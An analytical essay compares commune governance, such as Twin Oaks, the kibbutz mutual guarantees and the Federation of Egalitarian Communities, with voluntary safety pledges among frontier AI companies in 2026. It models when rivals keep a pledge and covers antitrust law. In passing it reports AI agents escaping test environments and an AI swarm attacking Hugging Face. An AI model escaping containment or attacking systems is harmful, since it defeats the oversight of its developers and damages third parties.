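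The organisers singled out Anthropic because it presents itself as a safety company. The Future of Life Institute had given xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades for safety that summer, but no comparable coalition formed against them. It is fair to criticise hypocrisy, but if a company suffers more for weakening a strict promise than for never making one, its rivals have a reason to promise as little as possible.

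### Leaving a commune and leaving a pledge

When people leave a commune, they mostly stop affecting it. A Winter Shaker who leaves in the spring stops eating the community's food, and former members can't leave dirty plates in the kitchen. The remaining members may still miss a good cook, and those who stayed at The Farm had to pay off debts that others had helped to run up.

A company that leaves a safety pledge keeps building AI models. Suppose five companies each have a 0.2 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year if they run their safety tests, and a 1 per cent chance if they don't. If all five run the tests, the total risk is about 1 per cent. If one leaves the pledge and stops testing, the total rises to about 1.8 per cent, so the four that stayed face nearly twice the risk they did before.

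Hirschman argued that nobody can fully leave when a good or harm reaches everyone, which gives people a reason to stay and use their voice. A parent who moves a child to a private school, for example, still has to live among people whom the state school taught badly. The same argument applies to AI companies, since their executives would share in any disaster. But unlike the parent, the executives have competitive reasons to leave a pledge, and the public can't opt out of the risk at all.

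Letting members leave peacefully is much less useful to a group of AI companies than to a commune. Twin Oaks can benefit when people who dislike its labor quota leave, but if Company E leaves, the other signatories lose whatever influence they had over it.

AI developers could discourage departures as the kibbutzim did, by giving signatories something valuable that they would lose if they left. The closest existing example is the information about threats and model weaknesses that members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share. Cutting off a company that weakened its safeguards would penalize it, but would also leave its models easier to attack, which would hurt the public. Withholding government contracts or access to scarce computing power would be better, because that would slow a careless company down.

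A pledge could also make leaving slower. Anthropic promises to publish any new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, so it could announce a weaker rule in the morning and rely on it that afternoon without breaking that promise. A six-month notice period would burden an honest company little in most cases, and would give its staff, customers and government time to object while the old rule still applied.

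## Shared belief and identity

Some people stay in a commune and follow its rules even when they could easily leave. They may share its beliefs, feel that they belong there, or be loyal to its leader. Suppose Ann lives in a commune because she thinks private property is wrong, Ben because his friends are there, and Carol because she admires the founder. Ann loses her reason to stay if the members vote to stop sharing their income, and Carol loses hers if the founder disappears with the savings. Ben will probably stay in either case, as long as his friends do.

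In *Gemeinschaft Revisited*, Brint argues for studying shared beliefs, social ties and feelings of similarity separately. (*Gemeinschaft* is the German word sociologists use for a close-knit community.) He thinks sociologists have learned far more this way than by studying "community" as a whole. He points out that small groups don't always share a way of life, and that people who deal with each other for years don't always become fond of each other.

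A safety pledge needs people like Ann, because Ben and Carol might keep a rule for years but would give it up if their friends or their leader did.

### What made people feel they belonged

The best data on this come from Benjamin Zablocki, who studied 120 communes for *Alienation and Charisma* (1980). In 1974 and 1975 his team sent observers to 60 urban ones in six metropolitan areas, from Boston to Los Angeles, and gave members questionnaires. The communes varied widely. In some, the average member spent almost 24 hours a day on site, and in others less than ten, barely enough time to sleep, dress and eat. One, Old Plantation, existed to help its members pursue their individual goals.

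Vaisey (2008), in *Three Essays on Moral Culture*, reanalysed data from 50 of these urban communes to find out what made members feel they belonged. He combined an observer's rating of how strongly members felt like a "we" with their answers to five questions, such as whether the others were their true family and whether anyone there would care what happened to them. The best question was whether they would take an imaginary $10,000, worth more than $60,000 today, to leave and never live with the other members again, apart from relatives. The share who said they would definitely refuse averaged 46 per cent and ranged from zero to 100 per cent across the communes.

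Vaisey then compared two kinds of explanation for belonging. One is that it comes from how a group is organised: how much time members spend together, how alike they are, how much authority the leaders have, and how much the group demands of its members. The other is that it comes from a shared moral order, meaning common beliefs about right and wrong that members act on. He measured shared moral order by observers' ratings of how far members agreed and how much their ideology mattered, and by members' answers to two questions, such as whether they distrusted anything that tried to tell them the right way to live.

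| | Correlation with belonging | Effect after allowing for the other factors |
|---|---|---|
| Shared moral order | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Demands on members | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Authority | 0.38 | –0.60 |
| Time together | 0.36 | –0.19 (could be chance) |

The last column shows how much belonging changes, in standard deviations, when one factor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. Shared moral order was by far the best predictor of belonging. Similarity in age, education and social class made no clear difference. Among communes with equally strong shared beliefs, those with more authority had less belonging. Authority correlated with more belonging overall only because communes with strong leaders also tended to have strong shared beliefs. Vaisey suggests that people need a shared answer to why they are doing all this, and that taking orders without one alienates them.

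Christian communes scored higher than average on belonging and hippie communes lower, but neither stood out once Vaisey controlled for the other factors. This suggests that strong shared beliefs can produce belonging even if they aren't religious, which is mildly encouraging for secular groups such as companies.

Vaisey also looked at combinations of factors, and organisation mattered more in that analysis. Only communes that scored high on all four factors in the table reliably had a strong sense of belonging. Communes with weak shared beliefs mostly lacked it, however they organised themselves. Shared belief therefore seems to be necessary, or nearly so, but not enough by itself.

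The two analyses are hard to reconcile fully because the four factors tended to occur together. About 60 per cent of the communes were high on all four or low on all four. The regression implies that belonging should be strongest where beliefs and demands are strong and authority is weak, but only one commune in the data fitted that description. The data also can't show whether shared belief or belonging came first, since people who already feel like a family may come to agree with each other.

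The observers distinguished shared belief from belonging. Only 43 per cent of the communes they rated as having a strong "we" feeling also got a high rating for agreement on ideology. A more serious limitation for the comparison with AI is that Vaisey measured neither survival nor obedience to rules, and a member could turn down $10,000 to stay with the group but still never do the chores.

### Love and instability

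Zablocki is often cited for finding that communes with more pairs of members who loved each other were more likely to lose members or break up. His team had asked members of the urban communes to describe their relationship with every other member, including whether it was loving, tense or jealous.

Vaisey's reanalysis doesn't test this, but one of his checks suggests something similar. Communes where sexual relationships kept shifting had a much weaker sense of belonging (a correlation of –0.65), although the effect was no longer clear after he allowed for the other factors.

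The number of loving pairs may explain part of the finding. Ten people form 45 pairs. If all 45 are loving and each has a 5 per cent chance of ending badly in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 90 per cent. With only ten loving pairs, it is 40 per cent. In a shared house, a bad ending affects everyone. But love may not have been the cause. People looking for intense relationships may have chosen communes with few rules, which were fragile anyway.

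Friendship has been an unreliable basis for cooperation in AI too. Anthropic's founders worked together at OpenAI before they left to compete with it. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, fell out with Sam Altman, started xAI and sued OpenAI.

### Loyalty to a leader

A charismatic group forms around a strong leader, without whom it might not exist. According to *charismatic movements*, part of an introductory psychology text, such a group need not be religious. A writer in Communities (2026) recalls spending several years in each of two such groups, at a time when the modern world seemed to make no sense, and credits charismatic leadership with creating and maintaining a very unconventional way of life. A trusted leader can get people to accept rules they would never have agreed on by themselves, as George Rapp did with celibacy.

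In Vaisey's data, charisma correlated modestly with belonging (0.31) but had no clear effect once he allowed for other factors. Leaders may still have mattered, because they may be the reason that members shared beliefs.

A leader's hold on a group lasts only while followers keep their faith in him. In *Dilemmas of Charismatic Leadership*, Johnson (1979) argued that the steps leaders take to strengthen their position can end up undermining it, even when they work. He applied this to the Peoples Temple, whose leader, Jim Jones, moved his followers from California to a jungle settlement in Guyana. More than 900 people died there in November 1978, in a mass murder and suicide that Jones ordered. Isolation can backfire because it keeps critics away from the followers but also leaves the leader with nobody who will tell him he is wrong.

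Jonestown was an extreme case. The Farm also began with a charismatic teacher, but its members overturned the system he had set up and stayed. Still, some of the risk comes from practices that ordinary communes use to build commitment. The psychology text lists weakening members' ties to family and friends as a technique of charismatic groups, and this is much like what Kanter called renunciation. Members whose only company is the group will find it harder to disagree with it, and may come to treat outside criticism as an attack. Brint thinks only a few types of community are prone to intolerance, so strong identity carries this risk but does not always lead to it.

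The essay *Communes without Cults* proposes safeguards but offers no data on whether they work. It recommends that communes welcome visitors, limit officials' terms, open their accounts to all members and keep whoever runs the housing away from the businesses. It also recommends that each member hold three to six months' living expenses outside the commune, so that anyone can afford to leave. Such private savings are the opposite of the shared wealth that helped hold the kibbutzim together. In a group with a powerful leader, this safeguard seems worth the loss of some members.

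### Employer or profession

Employees of AI companies could identify with their employer or with their profession. Researchers at rival companies have often studied or worked together, or read each other's papers. Brint describes Barry Wellman's studies of East York, a close-knit part of Toronto, which found that residents had most of their social ties outside the neighbourhood. An AI researcher may likewise care more about the opinion of a former colleague at a rival company than that of their own company's sales team. If enough researchers agreed that a responsible person doesn't skip safety tests, they could hold their competing employers to the same norm.

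Doctors have a professional identity of this kind, but they can also lose their licence. AI researchers are not licensed, so their profession can do little more than disapprove when one of them helps to release an untested model.

Company loyalty, by contrast, works against caution. A founder and investor told Ruiz and You that people's lives in the start-up scene of the 2010s "sincerely and unironically" revolved around companies, down to wearing their clothes and attending their parties. Many employees also own shares. If a three-month delay cut a company's share price by 10 per cent, someone with $5 million in shares would lose $500,000. But shares don't always give staff a reason to oppose caution. The 7 per cent rise after Anthropic announced its six-week delay would have added $350,000 to the value of the same holding.

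AI researchers also disagree about what responsible conduct is. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has repeatedly dismissed fears of an AI takeover. Among people who share those fears, Amodei thinks that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, while some of the protesters outside his office want a pause. Vaisey's results suggest that members of a group without a shared moral order will struggle to feel like a "we", and AI researchers only partly share one.

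### The employees' statement of July 2026

The best evidence of an identity shared across companies is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

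The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and Anthropic's chief executive and chief science officer. Of the first 20 names, eight were from Anthropic, four from Google, four from OpenAI or its foundation, three from Meta and one from Thinking Machines. These companies recruit from each other and sell competing products, so it is striking that so many of their leading researchers signed the same text.

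The statement's signatories asked nothing of their own employers. None of them promised to refuse work on a dangerous model or to resign if their company skipped a test. An employee whose chief executive or chief scientist had also signed took little risk by signing. The companies employ many thousands of people, so most of their staff didn't sign, although some may never have seen the statement.

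The text also counts against the idea that shared identity is enough. The signatories wrote that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The signatories broadly agreed about the danger, and some ran companies or research departments, yet they thought they needed governments to help. John Schulman of Thinking Machines came closest to asking for voluntary rules. He wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

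Several things the signatories might have wanted did follow the employees' statement. In September the heads of several rival companies publicly backed a slower pace, and six companies signed the Accord, though it doesn't limit how fast they can go. Amodei mentions that the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is international but falls far short of a way to pace research. In November he proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. The statement may have helped bring some of this about, but so may the summer's hacking incidents and the approaching elections, and the order of events doesn't show which of them did.

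### Whether recruits spread good practices

Amodei bases his claim that recruits can change rival companies on Anthropic's hiring. He says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. When one of them accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. He writes that other companies almost always become "much more interested" in the practice after a few candidates have done this.

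This could well work for cheap practices. Suppose a rival loses five good researchers a year because it won't admit embedded evaluators, and each researcher is worth $10 million to it. It is losing $50 million a year, so it should admit evaluators if they cost less than that. But to avoid the same loss, it would not accept a testing delay that costs $1 billion. The rival could also offer those five people an extra $2 million each. If they accept, it keeps them for $10 million without admitting evaluators.

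Amodei names no practice that spread in this way and no company that copied one. A company can also be interested in a practice without adopting it. Amodei is well placed to know why people joined Anthropic, but less so to know why a rival changed its policy. He also has a stake in the argument, because it is part of his case for having a careful company in the lead. He thinks the effect is strongest when such a company leads, but he admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the field.

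Safety frameworks are a possible example. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and by May 2024 sixteen companies had promised in Seoul to publish one. The timing fits Amodei's account, but governments were pressing for such frameworks during the same months, and other companies could have copied Anthropic's simply because it was available. A better test would be whether practices that recruits often mentioned spread faster than practices that were equally easy to adopt but that recruits didn't often mention.

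The job market could also make careless companies worse. If the researchers who care most about safety gather at Anthropic, its rivals will have fewer employees who object when somebody proposes skipping a test. The parents in Hirschman's example had a similar effect on the declining state school when they took their children out of it. Amodei's mechanism can reduce the overall risk only if rivals respond to losing these people by changing their practices, not just by hiring people who care less.

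### When staff and company wanted different things

Google's experience with Project Maven is a fairly clean test of whether staff beliefs can bind a company. In 2018 Google was working on the project, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Several thousand employees signed a letter against the work, and some resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The employees had no vote and no legal backing, but they agreed with each other, and many of them would have been hard to replace.

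The victory was real but didn't last. In April 2024 Google dismissed dozens of employees after protests over a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it dropped its ban on AI for weapons, less than seven years after adopting it. Maven had been a small contract by Google's standards. By 2025 Google's competitors were seeking defence work too, so keeping the ban would have meant giving up more business. Staff opinion may also have changed, and some of the strongest objectors had left.

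Staff at OpenAI won a much bigger fight, but they weren't defending a safety rule. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought him back. Many were loyal to Altman or to each other. Many also expected to sell their shares soon at a high price, and those shares would have been worthless if the company collapsed. The board had accused Altman of not being candid with it but hadn't said that the dispute was about safety, so the letter doesn't show that employees put money ahead of caution. Carol and Ben would have signed that letter, and Ann might have felt she had to.

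Companies could make it easier for employees to act on their beliefs when those beliefs conflict with loyalty to a leader or colleagues. At East Wind, members can comment anonymously on newcomers, which lets them object without facing the newcomer's friends. An AI company could hold a similar anonymous vote before each major release, asking the people who worked on the safety tests whether the tests were good enough, and publish the result. Employees with shares would still have a reason to vote yes. But a company that released a model after 40 per cent of its testers had voted no would have to explain itself to customers, regulators and future recruits.

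## Agreements among separate communes and among rival companies

Employees can pressure their own company, but they have little influence over a competitor that skips its tests. This is the most serious objection to treating communes as a precedent, because housemates mostly gain when the others do well, while a company may gain when its rivals hold back. Agreements between separate communes are a closer parallel to agreements between companies, because each commune owns its land, keeps its own accounts and can survive without the others.

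### The Federation of Egalitarian Communities

The Federation of Egalitarian Communities dates from 1976 and includes Twin Oaks. A commune that wants to join must share its land and income, provide for its members' basic needs, practise non-violence, let everyone take part in decisions, oppose discrimination, conserve natural resources, and have some process for group communication. The federation's *Official FEC Statuses* (2025) also requires it to spend at least a year on trial before becoming a full member. Newcomers to Twin Oaks similarly spend six months as provisional members.

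The constitution of the Federation of Egalitarian Communities gives it formal powers to tax and expel member communes. Delegates can propose taxes in money and labour, which take effect if three-fifths of member communes ratify them. They can also expel a commune that deliberately or continually breaks the basic principles, or that repeatedly fails to pay taxes it could have paid. The accused commune first gets a chance to answer the charges and change its behaviour.

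Expelling a commune takes three-fifths of the votes cast, and the larger communes have more votes. Each has one vote for every member it supports, plus a number equal to the average membership of all the communes. In an invented federation of three communes, the average is 60 and the votes work out like this:

| Commune | Members | Votes | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 150 | 42% |
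| B | 75 | 135 | 38% |
| C | 15 | 75 | 21% |

The formula protects the smallest commune, which has 8 per cent of the people and 21 per cent of the votes. It also protects the largest, A, which could block its own expulsion if it were allowed to vote, because an expulsion needs 216 of the 360 votes and B and C have only 210 between them. An AI pledge that gave the biggest companies the most votes could have the same problem, and those companies' breaches would matter most.

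The federation used to run a labour exchange in which communes could owe each other work. Delegates replaced it in 2025 because, according to the federation's *FEC Exchange Program Policy* (2025), it had "falsely assumed parity between communities". Nobody tracks labour debts now. The federation pays for travel, visitors earn full credit at home, and their hosts expect them to work at least two hours a day. This rule is "not strictly enforced", but people who consistently ignore it may not get another trip. An hour of work earns one credit inside Twin Oaks because everyone there uses the same system, but the federation couldn't make this work between communes with different systems. AI companies would probably find it just as hard to agree that a week of safety testing at one company was worth a week at another.

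The most valuable benefit of membership is probably PEACH, a fund for large medical bills. Ludwig (2014) explains in *PEACH and DRMIA* that income-sharing communes set it up partly so that one member's illness couldn't bankrupt a whole commune. A small commune would struggle to provide such a fund for itself, so the threat of losing access could be a serious sanction. But PEACH governs itself independently of the federation, according to *What Does the FEC Do?*, and around 2009 it admitted Dancing Rabbit, which doesn't share income. That made sense for an insurer, since a bigger pool is safer, but it also meant a commune could have the benefit without following the federation's most demanding rule.

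Many communes have joined the federation and later left, and it describes itself as in an "active rebuilding phase". A commune that leaves keeps its land, members and businesses, just as a company that leaves a pledge keeps its models. The federation has lasted fifty years, but its main requirements are things its members were already doing. Twin Oaks, for example, gives up nothing by promising other communes that its members will share their income, because they already do. AI companies that pledged to slow down would have to do something they otherwise wouldn't.

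### Mutual aid among the kibbutzim

The kibbutz federations asked for much more. According to *Whither Kibbutz*, a series of essays on Michael Livni's website, each federation gave its kibbutzim an unlimited guarantee of mutual aid, so a prosperous kibbutz could have to help pay the debts of one it had never dealt with. This reassured banks, but they also knew that Israeli governments had repeatedly rescued cooperative farms in the 1950s and 1960s, so the arrangement never depended on the kibbutzim alone.

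*Whither Kibbutz* reports that when the debt crisis came in 1985, many kibbutzim and the federations' own financial institutions no longer had the assets to cover their debts. One of the two big federations began abolishing its unlimited guarantee that year, and the other followed. A debt settlement in 1986 proved inadequate. The total debt had reached nearly $6 billion, or about $50,000 per member, by the time of a further restructuring in 1989, according to The Forward, an American Jewish newspaper. The state stepped in again in the mid-1990s, and the finance minister warned that some kibbutzim might have to be dismantled if this rescue failed too. The opposition called the rescue an attempt to buy votes, according to JTA's *Israel bails out kibbutzim plan is attacked by the Likud*.

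The guarantee failed because everyone needed it at once. Suppose ten kibbutzim each have $1 million to spare. If an eleventh falls $5 million short, the ten can cover it for $500,000 each. If five of the ten then fall $5 million short as well, the remaining five have at most $5 million to meet a gap of $25 million, so it makes sense for each of them to leave the guarantee.

The guarantee may also have made the crisis worse. *Cooperative credit in agriculture* (1993), a study of Israel's cooperative family farms, concluded that mutual liability had encouraged overborrowing and "could not be enforced when needed". Those farms were not kibbutzim, but they had a similar arrangement and ran into the same crisis. The only kibbutz federation that kept its guarantee was a small religious one, now with 19 kibbutzim. It had stayed out of the financial markets and limited its investments, so its members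 did not need the guarantee and the federation could afford to keep it.

A safety pledge is vulnerable to the same kind of strain. If one company has a bad quarter, its rivals can reasonably insist that it keep to the rules. But a breakthrough by someone outside the pledge gives every signatory a reason to cut its testing at the same time, and none is in a good position to criticize the others.

### When breaking a rule pays

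Competing companies have tried self-regulation before, and the best-known test of it is discouraging. American chemical companies launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30 to 14 per cent in a decade. The trade association made all of its roughly 180 members adopt more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and graded its own progress, and the association had expelled nobody for falling behind. One of its board members called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with other chemical companies and found that the members were, if anything, cleaning up more slowly. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain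 without explicit sanctions. Dirtier companies may have had more reason to join, and the study can't show what those companies would have done otherwise. The industry later added a compulsory security programme with outside checks, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), and King has since written that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

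A simple model shows when a company would keep a rule without any such threat. Suppose it can gain *g* by breaking the rule once. With probability *p* the other companies find out, and they then make it lose *L* in every later round, for instance by shutting it out of shared information. The company discounts the future, so that a dollar in the next round is worth only *d* dollars now, where *d* is between 0 and 1. A dollar two rounds away is worth *d*², and so on. If the company is caught, its later losses are worth

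*L* × (*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …) = *L* × *d* / (1 − *d*)

Keeping the rule is therefore worthwhile if *p* × *d* × *L* / (1 − *d*) is at least *g*. If *g* is 5 and *L* is 1, the gain from a breach is five times the loss from one round of punishment.

| *d* | Value now of all later losses, if caught | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 19 | 26% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 56% |
| 0.85 | 5.7 | 88% |
| 0.8 | 4 | None is enough |
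| 0.5 | 1 | None is enough |

If *d* is 0.9, the others have to catch a breach somewhat more than half the time to deter it. If *d* is 0.5, even certain detection doesn't deter a breach, because the breach gains 5 and the punishment takes away only 1.

A company's *d* can be low because it is impatient, but also because it thinks the game may end soon. Someone who expects to spend the next twenty years at Twin Oaks has a *d* close to 1, since they will keep living with the same people. A company that expects the winner of the AI race to gain a lasting lead has a lower *d*. Once it is far enough ahead, it no longer needs its rivals' information or good opinion, and if a rival wins instead, a good reputation won't be worth much. If it thinks there is an even chance in each round that somebody will win for good, its *d* can't be higher than 0.5. Breaching the agreement might also win the race,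 and then *g* would be far more than 5.

### The September calls

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) described the companies as facing a prisoner's dilemma, the same problem as on the ten-person farm. Altman said the Hugging Face hack had forced OpenAI to pause its training.

Amodei proposed a plan to slow AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He wrote that he had seen little point in a pause in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and because a more capable swarm with the same faults as the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He thought that even a year or two of extra time could greatly reduce the risk. Under his plan, every company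 would first have embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states.

Musk endorsed the essay an hour after it appeared, Altman had endorsed it by lunchtime, and Hassabis did so that evening. Berkowitz pointed out that they had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant.

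In the model, embedded evaluators would raise *p*, perhaps by a lot. The endorsements had no obvious effect on *L*, since nobody said what would happen to a company that agreed to slow down and then didn't. The bigger difficulty is *d*, because Amodei's reason for alarm, that AI is starting to improve itself, is also a reason to expect that a lead of a few months could become permanent. A speed limit would make a sudden win less likely and so raise *d*, which would make the limit easier to keep. But the companies would have to obey it for a while before they got that benefit.

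The model leaves out the possibility that executives fear their own products. If a company believes that skipping a test could cause a disaster that ruins it too, the breach is worth less to it. If *g* fell from 5 to 0.5, a 50 per cent chance of detection would be enough even with *d* at 0.5. This fear is the best reason to take the September statements seriously, but it works only for companies that have it, and each must also believe that the others do.

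### What the companies have done since

The first result was a lawsuit. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's company, formerly xAI) on 18 September. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed, mostly on that one Saturday, to slow down, and that subscribers would get less for their money.

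Altman promised that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), and Anthropic has begun working with its own. Later in September, OpenAI paused training for a second time after its agents again escaped from a test environment, Fortune reports. The Accord followed, and then Anthropic's six-week delay at the end of November. That month Amodei also outlined a law based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems taking over their own improvement, and a slower overall pace. The September calls do not seem to have led to a joint limit on the pace of development.

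David Sacks had dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and they have partly done so. OpenAI's two pauses are weak evidence, because its agents keep escaping and it has its own reasons to stop and investigate. Anthropic's delay is better evidence, because Sacks had suggested that the talk of slowing down might be an "election-season psyop", and the delay came nearly four weeks after the election. But Anthropic delayed only one model, and its rivals made no public promise to match the delay.

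### Competition law

American law makes the second step of Amodei's plan risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh most such agreements case by case but treat a few kinds as illegal whatever the justification, including agreements between competitors to restrict output. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could closely resemble one of these. Safety may not be a defence. When an association of engineers claimed that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

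Felstead compares several versions of a scheme in which a company pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and the other companies pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger.

| Version | Legal risk | Why a company would comply |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Public pressure |
| Each has a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses | Intermediate | Its own contract |
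| The companies sign a formal agreement with each other | High | Its promise to its rivals, and any penalties attached |

Commitments, inspections and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove that the companies had an agreement. The law therefore gives companies a reason to choose the version with the smallest *L*. King and Lenox also attribute some of Responsible Care's leniency to competition rules, which often limit the penalties a trade association can impose on its members.

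The antitrust risk may be smaller than it looks, because a court might be more lenient towards a pause that an independent evaluator triggers to prevent a catastrophe than towards engineers protecting their fees. But a company that loses in court pays three times the damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government decides not to. A cautious lawyer could therefore advise a company not to sign even if the lawyer didn't think the agreement was illegal.

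Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety, while Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators by October about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The headline suggests that the administration suspected them of trying to keep competitors out. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission had already doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

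Competition lawyers are a little more sympathetic. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of a panel of experts in November. Most opposed an exemption, and one recalled a long history of industries using safety as cover for standards that hurt competitors. But the most common view was that agency guidance would help, such as a letter telling companies in advance whether a particular plan was acceptable. This seems better than an exemption, because a letter about one testing agreement would remove much of the fear without letting a few very large companies decide together how fast their industry moves.

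### Chinese developers

Even a legal agreement among American companies would leave out their Chinese competitors. Berkowitz noted that nobody in China was having a similar moment of doubt in September. Amodei reasons that the American lead limits any slowdown. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should protect it.

How long a lead lasts depends on how much the leader slows down. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and agree to work at 80 per cent of their normal speed, while Chinese developers don't slow down. The Americans lose 2.4 months of their lead every year, so it lasts two and a half years. At half speed they lose six months a year, so it lasts one year. The Americans could therefore slow down modestly without any agreement from China, but not pause for long. The lead may last longer than these figures suggest, because developers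 who are behind learn from those in front and could also slow down when there is less to copy.

Amodei also described agreements that governments might reach with China. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have both sides test models before release, and the hardest would limit the speed at which AI improves itself. He compared the last to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers. But a training run in a data centre is much harder to see from outside than missile silos, which satellites could count, so *p* would be low where the temptation to cheat was greatest. Chinese companies sometimes join international pledges, as Zhipu.ai did at Seoul, but that pledge let each signatory set its own limits.

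### For and against voluntary coordination

The main argument for voluntary coordination is that it can start now. Congress has passed no law that would set the pace of AI development, and embedded evaluators needed only a decision by the company that let them in. Frontier AI companies are also few, so they can watch each other more easily than 180 chemical manufacturers could. And an industry body can work well when a regulator backs it. King and Lenox mention the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear plants inspect one another. It has twice passed its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which inspected the plant and in one case ordered a shutdown.

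Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doesn't believe that monitoring works without government force. Amodei had cited the supervisors inside banks as a precedent, and Karpf replies that they are there only because the government requires it. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the people at the next desk earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and if the company's backers match those salaries, the evaluators won't be independent. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. His argument about pay is strong, although a levy on all the companies, collected and spent by someone else, would partly answer it.

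A joint pledge can also do harm. King and Lenox warn that a shared standard can act as a "smoke screen" by making careless companies look the same as careful ones. Without Responsible Care, each chemical company would have had to answer the public in its own way, and people could have compared the answers. An AI company that skips its tests can likewise point to its signature on the Accord. Publishing each company's results separately would reduce this problem, but a careless company has a strong reason to resist it.

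Judging by the model, voluntary coordination is worth attempting for sharing information about attacks. A company gives up little by sharing and often benefits, so *g* is small and a weak penalty is enough. Slowing down in a close race has a large *g* and needs a strong penalty. With *d* at 0.5 and evaluators who catch nine breaches in ten, *L* would have to be more than five times as large as in the example, and rivals have no lawful way to impose a penalty of that size on each other. A government could do it by withholding contracts. Felstead would prefer that Congress require a pause when an AI model crosses a set danger threshold. That would also remove most of the competition-law problem, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring, but the pause would no longer be voluntary.
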